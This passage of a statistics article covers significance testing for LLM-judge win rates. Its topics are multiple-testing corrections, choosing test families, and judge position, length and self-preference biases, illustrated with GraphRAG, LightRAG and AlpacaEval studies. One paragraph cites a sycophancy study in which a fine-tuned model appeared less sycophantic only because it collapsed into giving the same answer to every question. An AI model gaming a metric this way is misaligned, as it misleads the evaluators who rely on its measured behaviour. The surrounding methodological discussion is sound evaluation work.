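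Three of the criteria were qualities the researchers wanted in an answer: comprehensiveness, diversity of perspectives, and "empowerment" (how well the answer helps a reader make informed judgements). The fourth, directness, was a control. A direct answer is specific and concise, which conflicts with being comprehensive and diverse, so the researchers didn't expect any system to win on all four. If the judge had preferred GraphRAG's answers whatever the criterion, GraphRAG would have won on directness too, but ordinary RAG was ahead on directness in all ten of its comparisons, with win rates from 54% to 65%. This shows the judge's choices depend on the criterion, but it doesn't rule out a bias that affects only some criteria, such as mistaking length for comprehensiveness.

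### How a 57% win rate can have a Z of −4.1

On podcast comprehensiveness, C2 had a win rate of 57.28% against source-text summarisation, with a Z of −4.1. (The minus sign carries no information, because the published Z-values are negative whichever system is ahead.) The simple formula for 125 comparisons gives a much smaller value:

$$z = \frac{0.5728 - 0.5}{0.5/\sqrt{125}} = 1.63$$

That formula is only for scores of 0 and 100. An average of five judgements, many of them ties, is usually much closer to 50. One win and four ties, for example, give an average of 60. This invented set of question averages reproduces both published numbers:

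| Average score | 100 | 80 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 12 | 11 | 30 | 54 | 12 | 5 | 1 |

The mean is 57.28 and the standard deviation is about 19 points, so the standard error is 1.7 points instead of 4.5. The Wilcoxon test drops the 54 questions with an average of exactly 50 and ranks the other 71 by their distance from 50, which gives a Z of about 4.1. The real data also contained many near-ties. A majority vote by Edge and colleagues over the five judgements produced a winner in only 33% of comparisons on comprehensiveness and 39% on diversity.

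The spread of the question averages varies between tests, so win rates about equally far from 50% can have very different Z-values. C0 was 5.5 points above 50% against source-text summarisation on news comprehensiveness, with a Z of −2.03. C1 was 4.8 points below 50% on podcast empowerment, with a Z of −3.76. Readers therefore can't check a p-value from the win rate and the number of questions alone, and researchers should also publish the standard deviation of the question averages.

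The Z-values may be somewhat too large, because the Wilcoxon test treats all 125 questions for a dataset as independent when they are related. A model invented five users for each dataset, five tasks for each user and five questions for each task. If scores for questions from the same task had a correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be 1.4, which would reduce a Z of 2.84 to about 2.4.

### Fifteen tests or 120

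We can work out the size of the family from the published p-values, although the paper's description of its correction doesn't give it. Holm's procedure multiplies the smallest p-value in a family by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on. The table shows this calculation for five of the 15 tests of diversity on the podcast dataset. The five tests against ordinary RAG have larger Z-values, so they take the first five ranks.

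| Comparison | Z | Uncorrected p | Rank among 15 | Multiplier | Product | Published p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 and C2 | −3.27 | 0.0011 | 6 | 10 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| C1 and C3 | −2.98 | 0.0029 | 7 | 9 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| C2 and source texts | −2.84 | 0.0045 | 8 | 8 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| C0 and C3 | −2.60 | 0.0093 | 9 | 7 | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| C3 and source texts | −2.39 | 0.0168 | 10 | 6 | 0.101 | 0.1 |

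The products match the published values, so the researchers must have corrected each group of 15 tests separately. The next table shows the third result, a 57.12% win rate for C2, corrected within different families of tests. Except for the 0.036, which the paper reports, the table's figures are independent calculations from the paper's Z-values.

| Family | Tests | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
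| Diversity on podcasts | 15 | 0.036 | 0.008 |
| GraphRAG against source texts, on comprehensiveness and diversity | 16 | 0.045 | 0.010 |
| Diversity on both datasets | 30 | 0.063 | 0.008 |
| All criteria on podcasts | 60 | 0.16 | 0.010 |
| Everything except directness | 90 | 0.22 | 0.009 |
| Everything | 120 | 0.29 | 0.010 |

Holm's correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests not yet rejected, which is 8 in the smallest family and 65 in the largest. Benjamini-Hochberg divides each p-value by the share of tests with p-values at least as small. That share is roughly half in every family here, so the choice of family makes little difference to the Benjamini-Hochberg results.

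The same recalculation gives the number of significant results in the whole evaluation:

| Procedure | Eight families of 15 | One family of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 52 | 42 |
| Holm | 56 | 45 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | about 68 | about 65 |

Switching from Holm to Bonferroni loses three or four significant results, while combining the eight families loses ten or eleven. The choice of family therefore matters more than the choice between these two procedures, which control the same error rate. Controlling the false discovery rate instead makes a bigger difference than either change.

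The paper's main conclusion doesn't depend on which tests are corrected together. GraphRAG and source-text summarisation both beat ordinary RAG on comprehensiveness and diversity in all 20 comparisons, and all 20 results are significant even with Bonferroni's correction for 120 tests. The paper also concludes that GraphRAG, apart from C0, is slightly but consistently better than summarising the source texts. All 12 relevant win rates are above 50%, so the direction is consistent, but only seven are significant with the published correction. Applying Holm to all 120 tests reduces this to six, because C2's result on podcast diversity, which the paper cites as evidence, is no longer significant.

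A second experiment doesn't support C2's advantage in diversity on podcasts either. Edge and colleagues extracted the factual claims from every answer, then measured comprehensiveness by the number of claims and diversity by the number of clusters of similar claims. They found no significant difference between GraphRAG and source-text summarisation on either measure. C2's advantage is therefore best treated as a tentative result that needs further testing.

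### One family for a whole paper, or one per metric

Some researchers put every test in a paper into one family. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) trained small models not to change their answers to match a user's stated view. Their paper reports 166 tests, covering several reward functions, base models and rival methods. They applied Benjamini-Hochberg to all 166 at a 5% level, and 77 remained significant, with p-values up to 0.0228. They argue that the false discovery rate is a property of the entire set of comparisons a paper reports.

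Correcting all 166 tests together prevents researchers from choosing convenient families, but strong results in some experiments then make the threshold more lenient for the others. If seven tests on one base model produced only one low p-value, 0.02, that result would be significant in the family of 166 but not in a family of seven, where a single rejection requires a p-value of at most 0.007.

One of the 77 results was misleading in a way that no multiple-testing correction could have fixed. A model trained with one of the reward functions appeared significantly less sycophantic under one prompt, but Mytsyk and colleagues pointed out that it had collapsed into giving the same answer to every question. Its accuracy on true-or-false questions was about 50%. The drop in measured sycophancy was real, because a model that always gives the same answer never changes it to please a user.

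Zhong and colleagues, in their study of meeting summaries, instead corrected within each metric. With Holm, GPT-4.1 mini's lead over GPT-5.1 on accuracy narrowly misses significance whether the family is the accuracy tests alone or all nine tests. With Benjamini-Hochberg, pooling all nine tests would have lowered the adjusted p-value from 0.053 to 0.023. The lead would have become significant because GPT-5.1 was far ahead on completeness and coverage. Those results have no bearing on whether GPT-4.1 mini is more accurate, so separate families are the better choice here.

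### Defining the family by the claim

A family should contain all the tests that could each lead to the same claim. If an evaluator will announce that a candidate "beats the baseline" after a significant win on any of four criteria, all four tests belong in one family. The US drug regulator's guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (FDA, 2022) applies the same reasoning to drugs that could succeed on any of several outcomes. With ten independent outcomes and no correction, an ineffective drug has about a 22% chance of appearing beneficial on at least one.

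The psychologist Mark Rubin argues that researchers need a correction only for this kind of joint claim. In *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024), he points out that running many tests raises the probability that at least one significant result is false, but not the probability that any particular one is. If a researcher asks only whether C2 is more diverse than source-text summarisation on podcasts, the false positive rate for that question is 5%, however many other questions the study contains. Rubin (2021) writes that researchers who apply a study-wide correction are worrying about "erroneous answers to questions that they are not asking".

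This logic holds for a question that someone chose before seeing the results. But readers mostly see the results that a paper's authors chose to put in the abstract or discussion. The case for correction is strongest when the authors would have highlighted whichever comparison came out significant. The relevant error rate is then the chance of at least one false positive among those comparisons, even if they word each finding as an individual claim.

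This rule doesn't settle every case. Pawitan and Sjölander (2020), in *Dealing with multiple testing*, note that if a family is all the tests in a paper, researchers can avoid correction by splitting their results across several papers. They also describe a cancer drug study that tested ten patient characteristics. The smallest p-value, 0.007 for a measure of how well patients function, becomes 0.07 after Bonferroni correction. Yet if the researchers shared only that variable with a second group that had always been interested in it, that group could reasonably call the same data significant. The two groups can differ because an error rate describes hypothetical repetitions of a study, and they imagine different repetitions.

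Fields often decide by convention which tests to correct together. Geneticists test roughly a million variants at a time, and according to Pawitan and Sjölander, they came to accept a p-value threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸ after years in which few published gene findings replicated. They usually apply this threshold separately to each trait, regardless of how many traits they study. The GraphRAG researchers similarly applied the Holm correction separately to each criterion. Language model evaluation doesn't seem to have a settled convention, so evaluators should state which tests they corrected together and why.

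### The case against routine correction

Rothman (1990), in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*, argued that corrections do more harm than good because reducing false positives increases false negatives. He warned that scientists who avoid every lead that might be wrong will miss important findings. He also objected to what he called the "universal null hypothesis", the idea that chance is the first explanation to consider for everything in a dataset. Science assumes that nature follows regular laws, so he thought it perverse to treat observations of nature as random numbers.

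The objection about false negatives is correct, and for win rates the increase in false negatives is large. The objection about the universal null hypothesis is weaker. As Frane replies, Bonferroni and similar methods control the family-wise error rate even if only some of the null hypotheses are true, so an evaluator who uses them doesn't have to assume that all of them are. Chance is also a plausible explanation for many results in model evaluation, such as a 2-point gain from rewording a prompt.

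Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, doubt that effects in social science are ever exactly zero, so they worry less about false positives than about getting the direction of an effect wrong or exaggerating its size. They recommend using a multilevel model instead of widening the confidence intervals. The model estimates all the effects together and moves each estimate towards the average.

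The 12 win rates in the earlier example, from 95 to 130 wins in 200, show how this works. Their mean $\bar{w}$ is 56.7% and their standard deviation is 5.2 points. Sampling error alone would give a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 3.5 points, so the true win rates seem to vary with a standard deviation $\tau$ of about $\sqrt{5.2^2 - 3.5^2} = 3.8$ points. The pooled estimate for setting $i$ is

$$\hat{\theta}_i = \bar{w} + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(w_i - \bar{w})$$

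The fraction is 0.54, so each estimate moves almost halfway to the mean. The highest win rate falls from 65.0% to 61.2%, and the lowest rises from 47.5% to 51.7%. The setting with 112 wins barely moves, from 56.0% to 56.3%, but its 95% interval narrows to roughly 51% to 61%, which excludes 50%. Even the uncorrected test doesn't reject 50% for this setting. Pooling can therefore strengthen the evidence for a difference, unlike a correction, because high win rates in the other settings count as evidence that this one is probably above 50% too.

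That inference is reasonable for similar settings, such as several sets of news questions. It would be a mistake for GraphRAG's four criteria, because the researchers expected directness to conflict with the others. A simple multilevel model would move GraphRAG's poor directness results towards its good comprehensiveness results. Gelman and colleagues acknowledge that a simple model assumes the effects are interchangeable, and that very different outcomes need a more complicated model.

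They also accept that uncorrected tests can be very misleading when true differences are small. They simulated eight schools whose coaching programmes had only slightly different effects, and compared every pair. In 47% of the simulations, at least one comparison was significant, and only 63% of the significant comparisons had the right direction. With the multilevel model, those figures were 5% and 89%. So they disagree with supporters of correction mostly about how to fix the problem. An evaluator who cites them to reject classical corrections should fit the multilevel model, not report the uncorrected p-values.

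### Planned and exploratory tests

An evaluator can avoid much of the difficulty by deciding before the evaluation which tests matter most. The FDA asks drug companies to specify a primary family of outcomes, a secondary family and all the planned analyses in advance. Anything else is exploratory. According to an FDA summary of its guidance, exploratory outcomes generally need no correction because they don't support definitive conclusions.

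A single primary test needs no correction either. In the cancer study, the researchers could have reported the p-value of 0.007 uncorrected if they had named that measure as their main interest beforehand. Pawitan and Sjölander add that researchers need no special justification for this choice, as long as they declare it in advance. An evaluator might name comprehensiveness on news questions as the primary test and treat the other 11 combinations of criterion and setting as exploratory.

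An evaluator with several important criteria can also rank them beforehand and test each in order at the full 5% level, stopping at the first non-significant result. A false rejection can happen only if the test rejects the first true null hypothesis in the order, and the chance of that is at most 5%. However, if the result on the first criterion is not significant, the later criteria go untested, even if the candidate did extremely well on the second.

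Exploratory results are still useful as long as the evaluator labels them as exploratory and tests the interesting ones on new prompts. Such follow-up tests are much cheaper for language models than for drugs. If the true difference between C2 and source-text summarisation in podcast diversity is as large as the observed one, a single planned test on 125 new questions would have about an 81% chance of being significant. The observed difference is probably an overestimate, since it was selected for being significant, so a larger sample would be wise.

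### Settings that nobody reports

A correction covers only the tests that the evaluator counts. Suppose an evaluator tries 60 independent combinations of prompt, dataset and judge instruction, none of which makes a difference, and reports only the best three. Bonferroni's threshold for three tests is 0.05/3, or 1/60. The chance that at least one of the 60 p-values falls below this threshold is 64%, so the evaluator would probably report a significant finding even after correcting for three tests.

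Multiple comparisons can be a problem even if the unreported tests were never run. Gelman and colleagues discuss a study that found that very attractive parents were more likely to have daughters (p = 0.015). The study compared parents who had the highest of five attractiveness ratings to all the others, but the researcher could have divided the ratings elsewhere or used data from other years. They count 20 plausible comparisons, which would lower the Bonferroni threshold to 0.0025. An evaluator has the same problem if they choose how to handle ties, or which judge to use, after seeing the verdicts.

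As a rough check, readers can divide 0.05 by the uncorrected p-value to find the largest number of tests for which the result would pass Bonferroni's correction. For a p-value of 0.0045, that number is 11, so the result is convincing if the evaluator plausibly tried five settings, and much less convincing if they tried 50.

### Claims that require several wins

Suppose a team will deploy a candidate only if it beats the baseline on all four of its criteria. The team can test each criterion at the 5% level without correction. If the candidate is no better than the baseline on some criterion, the team can wrongly conclude that it wins on all four only if the test on that criterion gives a false positive, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Adding criteria only makes the candidate harder to approve. An earlier FDA draft lists this situation, in which a drug must work on every primary outcome,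 among those that don't inflate the false positive rate.

Requiring a significant result on all four criteria reduces power. If the true win rate is 60% on each criterion and each test has 80% power, the chance of passing all four is $0.8^4 \approx 41\%$ when the tests are independent. Raising that chance to 80% requires about 95% power per test, which takes roughly 312 comparisons per criterion instead of 194. Positive correlation between the criteria makes passing all four more likely, so the number of comparisons needed is usually smaller.

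Between "any" and "all" is a claim that the candidate is better on at least $u$ of $n$ criteria. *Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"* (2012) explains how to test such claims in order, starting with $u = 1$. A simple version that uses Bonferroni's correction sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and calculates

$$p^{u/n} = (n - u + 1)\,p_{(u)}$$

For $u = 1$ this is Bonferroni's correction of the smallest p-value, and for $u = n$ it is the largest p-value with no correction. Suppose one-sided tests on four criteria give p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.018 and 0.20. The resulting values for $u = 1$, 2, 3 and 4 are 0.016, 0.033, 0.036 and 0.20. At the 5% level, the evaluator can therefore claim that the candidate is better on at least three of the four criteria. Holm's procedure also rejects three null hypotheses here and has the advantage of identifying which three.

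## When two equal systems would not score 50%

A correction for multiple tests limits the false positives that chance produces, but it doesn't help if the judge favours one system for a reason unrelated to quality. A test against 50% can detect a departure from an even split, whatever its cause. If the judge likes long answers and the candidate writes long answers, the true win rate is above 50% even if a careful reader would find the two systems equally good. Rejecting 50% is then correct, but it doesn't show that the candidate is better.

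### A candidate that always appears first

Suppose two systems are equally good, and the judge picks whichever answer comes first with probability $0.5 + b$. If the candidate's answer comes first in a share $f$ of the comparisons, its expected win rate is

$$f(0.5 + b) + (1 - f)(0.5 - b) = 0.5 + b(2f - 1)$$

A candidate that always comes first scores 50% plus $b$ against its equal. One that always comes second scores 50% minus $b$.

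An evaluator can measure $b$ by showing each pair in both orders. Let $F$ be the share of pairs in which the judge picks the first answer both times, and $S$ the share in which it picks the second both times. In the remaining pairs the same answer wins in both orders, so each position gets one win. The first position's share of all wins is then $F + (1 - F - S)/2$, which gives

$$b = \frac{F - S}{2}$$

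In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each MT-bench question twice and asked three judges to compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 picked whichever answer was shown first both times for 30% of pairs and whichever was shown second for 5%, so $b$ was 12.5 points. For an early Claude model, the shares were 75% and 0%, so $b$ was 37.5 points.

Position bias varies widely among newer judges. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured it for 21 judges on MT-bench and found 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. Repeating the same prompt doesn't reveal the bias. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had test-retest reliability above 0.95, but their position biases were among the largest in the study.

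These averages include many pairs in which one answer is clearly better, and position matters less for those pairs. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), which had judges rank texts that teachers had already ordered by difficulty, found position bias mostly on close pairs. The bias is therefore likely to be worst when systems are closely matched, which is also when a test against 50% is most useful.

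Judges sometimes favour the second position instead of the first. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions (p = 0.024). In *BayesJudge* (2026), the same model compared summaries in both orders. It picked whichever summary came second both times for 273 pairs, and whichever came first both times for 27. The prompt's layout may explain some of these reversals. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. When the article came before the two summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured the first summary by 26 points. When the article came after them, it favoured the second by 9. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. An evaluator therefore can't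 correct for a judge's bias by subtracting a figure reported in another paper.

### More comparisons make the error more convincing

The expected z-statistic for two equal systems, when the candidate always comes first, is the bias divided by the standard error:

$$E(z) = \frac{b}{0.5/\sqrt{n}} = 2b\sqrt{n}$$

The table shows the effect of a 3-point bias. In Norman and colleagues' study, 14 of the 21 judges had a larger bias.

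| Comparisons | Expected z-statistic | Chance of a significant result at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6 | 9% |
| 500 | 1.3 | 27% |
| 1,000 | 1.9 | 47% |
| 5,000 | 4.2 | 99% |

Without the bias, the last column would be about 5% in every row. With 5,000 comparisons, a typical result is a 53% win rate with an interval from 51.6% to 54.4% and a p-value of about 0.00002, which would still be significant after a Bonferroni correction for 2,000 tests. Collecting more data would narrow the interval, but it would still center on about 53% instead of 50%.

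An evaluator who has good reason to think the bias is at most 3 points can require the whole interval to lie above 53%. A 58% win rate from 200 comparisons fails this stricter rule, because its interval starts at 51.1%. The same win rate from 2,000 comparisons passes, with an interval from 55.8% to 60.1%. But removing the bias is better where possible, and position bias is the easiest kind to remove.

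### Randomising the order or judging both

If the evaluator tosses a coin for each prompt to decide which answer comes first, $f$ is 0.5 on average and the expected win rate of equal systems is 50% again. Each comparison between them is also a fair coin toss, so the binomial test needs no adjustment.

Judging each prompt in both orders cancels the average effect of order exactly, because the candidate gains $b$ in one order and loses it in the other. It also produces two linked verdicts per prompt, which the evaluator should average before testing, as with any repeated judgements. If the judge declares no ties, each prompt then scores 1 if the candidate wins in both orders, 0 if it loses in both, and 0.5 if it wins in only one.

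Suppose that on 200 prompts the candidate wins 80 in both orders, loses 50 in both, and has 70 flips. Its win rate is 57.5%, and only the 130 consistent prompts count towards the test:

$$z = \frac{80 - 50}{\sqrt{80 + 50}} = 2.63$$

Treating the 400 verdicts as independent would give 3.0. The size and direction of this error depend on the share of consistent prompts, $c$. Under the null hypothesis, the averaged scores have variance $0.25c$, so the correct standard error is $\sqrt{2c}$ times the one that assumes independence. Assuming independence therefore overstates the evidence when $c$ is above one half and understates it when $c$ is below one half.

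If position alone decides every verdict, $c$ is zero. The candidate wins every comparison in one order and loses every one in the other, so every prompt is a tie. The win rate is exactly 50% and the z formula becomes 0/0. This result contains no information about the systems, but a reader who sees only "50%" could mistake it for evidence that they are equal. Evaluators should therefore report the share of flips along with the win rate.

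A judge that decides only some prompts by position makes real differences look smaller. If it decides by position on 70% of prompts and prefers the candidate on 70% of the rest, the win rate averaged over both orders is only 56%. Detecting a 70% win rate with 80% power takes 47 decided comparisons, so this judge would need about 157 prompts, each in both orders. Verdicts often flip when the order changes. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark about advertising in chatbot answers, eight judges had an average error rate of 31% when the order changed, and the best had 24%.

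*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) follows a common rule of recording a win only if the same answer wins in both orders. This works as long as verdicts that flip when the order is swapped count as ties, not as losses for the candidate.

Letting the judge answer "Equal" does not reliably solve the problem. When Zarei and colleagues added that option to an ordinary preference prompt, disagreement between the two orders rose in six of eight settings. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never used the option, yet with the article first, its share of verdicts for the first summary rose from 76% to 85%. When judges rated one criterion at a time, adding the option and having them write an analysis of the summaries first reduced disagreement by 44% to 65%. Most of the resulting consistency came from ties, and the judges picked the same winner in both orders on only 9% to 29% of pairs.

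### Order effects in GPT-4o and GPT-5.4

*RAG vs. GraphRAG* (Han, Shomer and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries from ordinary RAG with summaries from a version of GraphRAG that searches for details about particular entities. The questions came from QMSum (meeting transcripts) and ODSum-story (stories). The table gives GraphRAG's win rate in each order. The last column estimates $b$ as half the difference between the two win rates.

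| Data and criterion | Judge | GraphRAG first | GraphRAG second | Average | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMSum, comprehensiveness | GPT-4o | 97% | 12% | 54% | 42.5 points |
| QMSum, comprehensiveness | GPT-5.4 | 44% | 12% | 28% | 16 points |
| QMSum, diversity | GPT-4o | 91% | 82% | 87% | 4.5 points |
| QMSum, diversity | GPT-5.4 | 62% | 38% | 50% | 12 points |
| ODSum-story, comprehensiveness | GPT-4o | 62% | 26% | 44% | 18 points |
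| ODSum-story, comprehensiveness | GPT-5.4 | 47% | 23% | 35% | 12 points |
| ODSum-story, diversity | GPT-4o | 63% | 55% | 59% | 4 points |
| ODSum-story, diversity | GPT-5.4 | 56% | 44% | 50% | 6 points |

In the first row, always putting GraphRAG first instead of second would change the reported result from an overwhelming loss to an overwhelming win. Han and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.4 reduces position bias without eliminating it. That is true for comprehensiveness, but on diversity GPT-5.4 had the larger bias on both datasets.

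The two judges' results also differ widely when averaged over both orders. On comprehensiveness for QMSum, GPT-4o slightly favours GraphRAG, while GPT-5.4 strongly favours ordinary RAG. Position can't explain that gap, because both averages weight the two orders equally.

### LightRAG against itself and against plain retrieval

Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains*, examined how researchers evaluate graph-based retrieval systems. They tested one such system, LightRAG, against itself by running it twice on the same questions and having a judge compare the two sets of answers. Reversing the order in which the judge saw the answers changed which set won, and the win rates differed by over 30 points.

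The next test varied answer length, with position balanced. A gap of 25 tokens between answers averaging about 200 tokens led to a difference of more than 50 points in win rate. In another comparison of LightRAG with itself, one set of answers was both longer and shown first. GPT-4o-mini gave that set 90% of the wins, and four other judges made the same kind of mistake. Two ordinary runs should have similar average lengths, so this looks like a deliberately unfavourable case.

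These biases matter for published results because, according to Zeng and colleagues, earlier evaluations always presented the two systems in the same order. Under that protocol, LightRAG beat plain retrieval by 72% to 28%. On 150 questions, a 72% win rate is 5.4 standard errors above 50%, so any significance test would have rejected a true win rate of 50%. But LightRAG's answers always came first and were usually longer. After Zeng and colleagues added their controls, plain retrieval was slightly ahead.

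The new protocol has three main controls:

- **Length.** The system with the shorter answer writes a new one to match the longer answer's length. If the lengths still differ by more than ten words after several attempts, a model adds text to the shorter answer without changing its meaning. The researchers discard the 15% of pairs for which this fails.
- **Order.** The judge scores both answers in both orders, and each answer gets its average score.
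- **Repetition.** The judge scores each order twice. The researchers also repeat the whole process 25 times, including writing the answers, and report the spread of the win rates.

On a dataset about agriculture, LightRAG won 39% of comparisons with plain retrieval under the new protocol, compared with the 67% originally reported. The drop is smaller than it looks because the new protocol allows ties. If a fifth of the comparisons were ties, LightRAG's win rate would be about 49% with each tie counted as half a win.

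The self-comparisons are convincing evidence that the original protocol could produce large false differences. The evidence that LightRAG has no real advantage is weaker. The new protocol also uses different questions, replaces the diversity criterion with relevance, and has the judge score answers from 0 to 5 instead of picking a winner, so readers can't attribute the fall from 72% to position and length alone. Lengthening the shorter answer also means judging text that the system wouldn't normally write, and it gives a system no credit for being concise.

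The study has no significance test either. The systems answered the same 150 questions in all 25 repetitions, so the variation in win rates between repetitions doesn't include the variation that new questions would add. Forty people rated the quality of the questions, but the study didn't compare the judge's verdicts on the answers with human verdicts.

### Why swapping can't remove every bias

The evaluator controls the order of the answers in the prompt, so it can put each system first equally often. Swapping the order does not change the answers' length, formatting or writing style. Suppose the judge favors longer answers, which adds $a$ to the candidate's win rate. Against an equally good system, the candidate's win rate is $0.5 + b + a$ when it comes first and $0.5 - b + a$ when it comes second. The average is $0.5 + a$, so the position effect cancels but the length effect remains. With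 enough comparisons, the length effect becomes statistically significant, as the position effect would if the order were not balanced.

Estimates of length bias conflict. Zarei and colleagues found that the longer summary won 74% of decided pairs, but the figure fell to 57% when they held every summary to about 10% of its article's length. Norman and colleagues found correlations below 0.011 between length and verdict for all 21 judges, and concluded that the bias is now small. The tasks differ, and Zarei's summaries were nearly paraphrases of each other, so judges had little besides length to distinguish them. But a correlation so close to zero is surprising even for an unbiased judge, since longer answers to open-ended questions are often more helpful. It seems unwise to assume that length no longer matters.

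The effect of length and repetition can also vary between judges. Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers with a reworded copy of a list they already contained. Two of their three judges preferred the padded version 91% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) found that repetition also made an answer less likely to win when the judge was o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. When both answers were right or both were wrong, making one repeat the question and answer several times at the end lowered its chance of winning from 65% to 29%. When exactly one was right, the repetition made little difference.

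A judge may also favour its own answers, or those of related models. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher when it judged itself than when people judged it, but they considered their data too limited to establish a bias. Zarei and colleagues found no overall self-preference in the one model that both wrote and judged summaries. The bias is hard to isolate because a model's writing and its judgments may both reflect the same view of what good writing is.

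An evaluator can sometimes avoid this problem by using the same model to write both sets of answers. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, GPT-5.1 wrote both sets and only the retrieval method differed, so any preference for GPT-5.1's style helped neither side. This doesn't work when the candidate and the baseline are different models, and the obvious choice is then a judge unrelated to either, although it may have stylistic preferences of its own.

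### Length-controlled win rates

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known statistical correction for answer length. AlpacaEval compares models with a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, on 805 instructions. Dubois and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when they asked it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked it to be detailed.

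Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. It first fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{candidate wins}) = \text{logistic}\left(\theta_d + \phi\,\tanh\left(\frac{\Delta_x}{s}\right) + \psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $\text{logistic}(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$, $\theta_d$ is the difference in strength between the two systems, and $\Delta_x$ is the candidate's length minus the baseline's on prompt $x$. The standard deviation of these differences is $s$, and $\phi$ measures how strongly length is associated with the verdict. The last term allows for some prompts being harder than others. The tanh function levels off, so a very large difference in length has little more effect than a large one.

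The second step sets $\Delta_x$ to zero and averages the predictions over the $n$ prompts:

$$w_{LC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \text{logistic}(\theta_d + \psi\,\gamma_x)$$

Two equal systems might give answers to a prompt that differ only in length, with the candidate's answer one standard deviation longer. If $\phi$ is 0.6, the length term is $0.6 \times \tanh(1) = 0.46$, and the candidate has a 61% chance of winning. Removing the length term brings this chance back to 50%.

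With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rates against itself ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%, instead of 22.9% to 64.3%. The win rate of Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about a third shorter than the baseline's, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. The correlation with Chatbot Arena's human rankings rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the evidence for that improvement is modest (p = 0.07). The correction worked better for some models than for others. It narrowed the range of Mixtral 8x7B's win rates from 13.7%–24.6% to 23.0%–23.7%, but Claude 2.1's win rate was still 12 points higher with the detailed prompt than with the concise one, compared with 15 points before.

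The method assumes that the evaluator wants a comparison at equal length. It also treats any association between length and winning as an effect of length. If a candidate's longer answers win because they contain more useful information, the regression removes part of a real advantage. Claude 2.1's remaining 12 points could mean that the correction is incomplete or that the detailed answers really were better, and the win rates alone can't show which. If a candidate's answers are nearly always longer than the baseline's, the evaluator also has few verdicts at equal length to check the prediction against.

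The objection is strongest for criteria such as comprehensiveness. An answer that covers eight relevant points will usually be longer than one that covers four, and few readers would call the judge biased for preferring it. Padding is different because it adds length without adding relevant content. *ASTRA-QA* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoids comparing lengths by checking each answer against a list of topics it should cover. The score rewards covering more of the list and penalises topics that don't belong on it, so a longer answer scores higher only if it adds relevant content.

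For general comparisons, it makes sense to report both the raw and the length-corrected win rates. The raw win rate compares the answers as users would receive them, and the corrected one estimates how much of the preference would remain if the answers were equally long. The binomial test doesn't apply to the corrected win rate, because it comes from a regression rather than a count of wins. The evaluator can instead resample the prompts, refit the regression each time and check whether the resulting confidence interval includes 50%.

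Recent work extends the same idea to other features. Remeli and Hardt add terms for length, headers, bold text, lists and whether an answer comes from the judge's own model family. If $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$ are the strengths of two models and $\mathbf{x}$ contains the differences in these features, the probability that model $i$ wins is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\theta_j - \theta_i - \mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x}}}$$

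where the weights $\mathbf{w}$ come from the data. On five benchmarks with known answers, these corrections barely changed the rankings, which already agreed well with the models' accuracy.

That is more reassuring for leaderboards than for a test against 50%. A bias of a few points rarely reverses the order of two very different models, but it can easily make two similar ones look different. Remeli and Hardt note that biases may affect absolute numbers more than rankings. Their results cover only questions with correct answers, so they don't show how much style matters when a judge compares travel articles.

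### Comparing a system with itself

An evaluator can check a protocol by running the same system twice and having the judge compare the two sets of answers. The answers should be sampled separately, because a bias may not show up on identical copies. Zheng and colleagues' judges always rated identical answers as ties, despite strong position biases on answers that were only similar.

If one set is always shown first, the result estimates $b$ directly. Detecting a small bias takes a large sample, about 2,200 comparisons for a 3-point bias with 80% power. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4.1-mini favoured the first answer on 17 of 29 questions. This is not significantly different from 50%, but the Wilson interval runs from 41% to 74%, so the true bias could be as large as 24 points towards the first answer or 9 points towards the second.

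If the evaluator randomises or swaps the order, the expected win rate is 50% even if the judge is heavily biased, because nothing distinguishes one set of answers from the other. A significant difference from 50% then points to a fault in the procedure, such as code that mixes up the labels or a test that treats linked verdicts as independent.

Self-comparison can't reveal a judge's preference for length, style or its own writing, because both sets of answers normally have these features to the same degree. Zeng and colleagues' new protocol passed this check: LightRAG came out about even against itself. But any protocol that balances the order of the answers should pass when the two sets have similar lengths, so the result is only weak evidence that the length control works.

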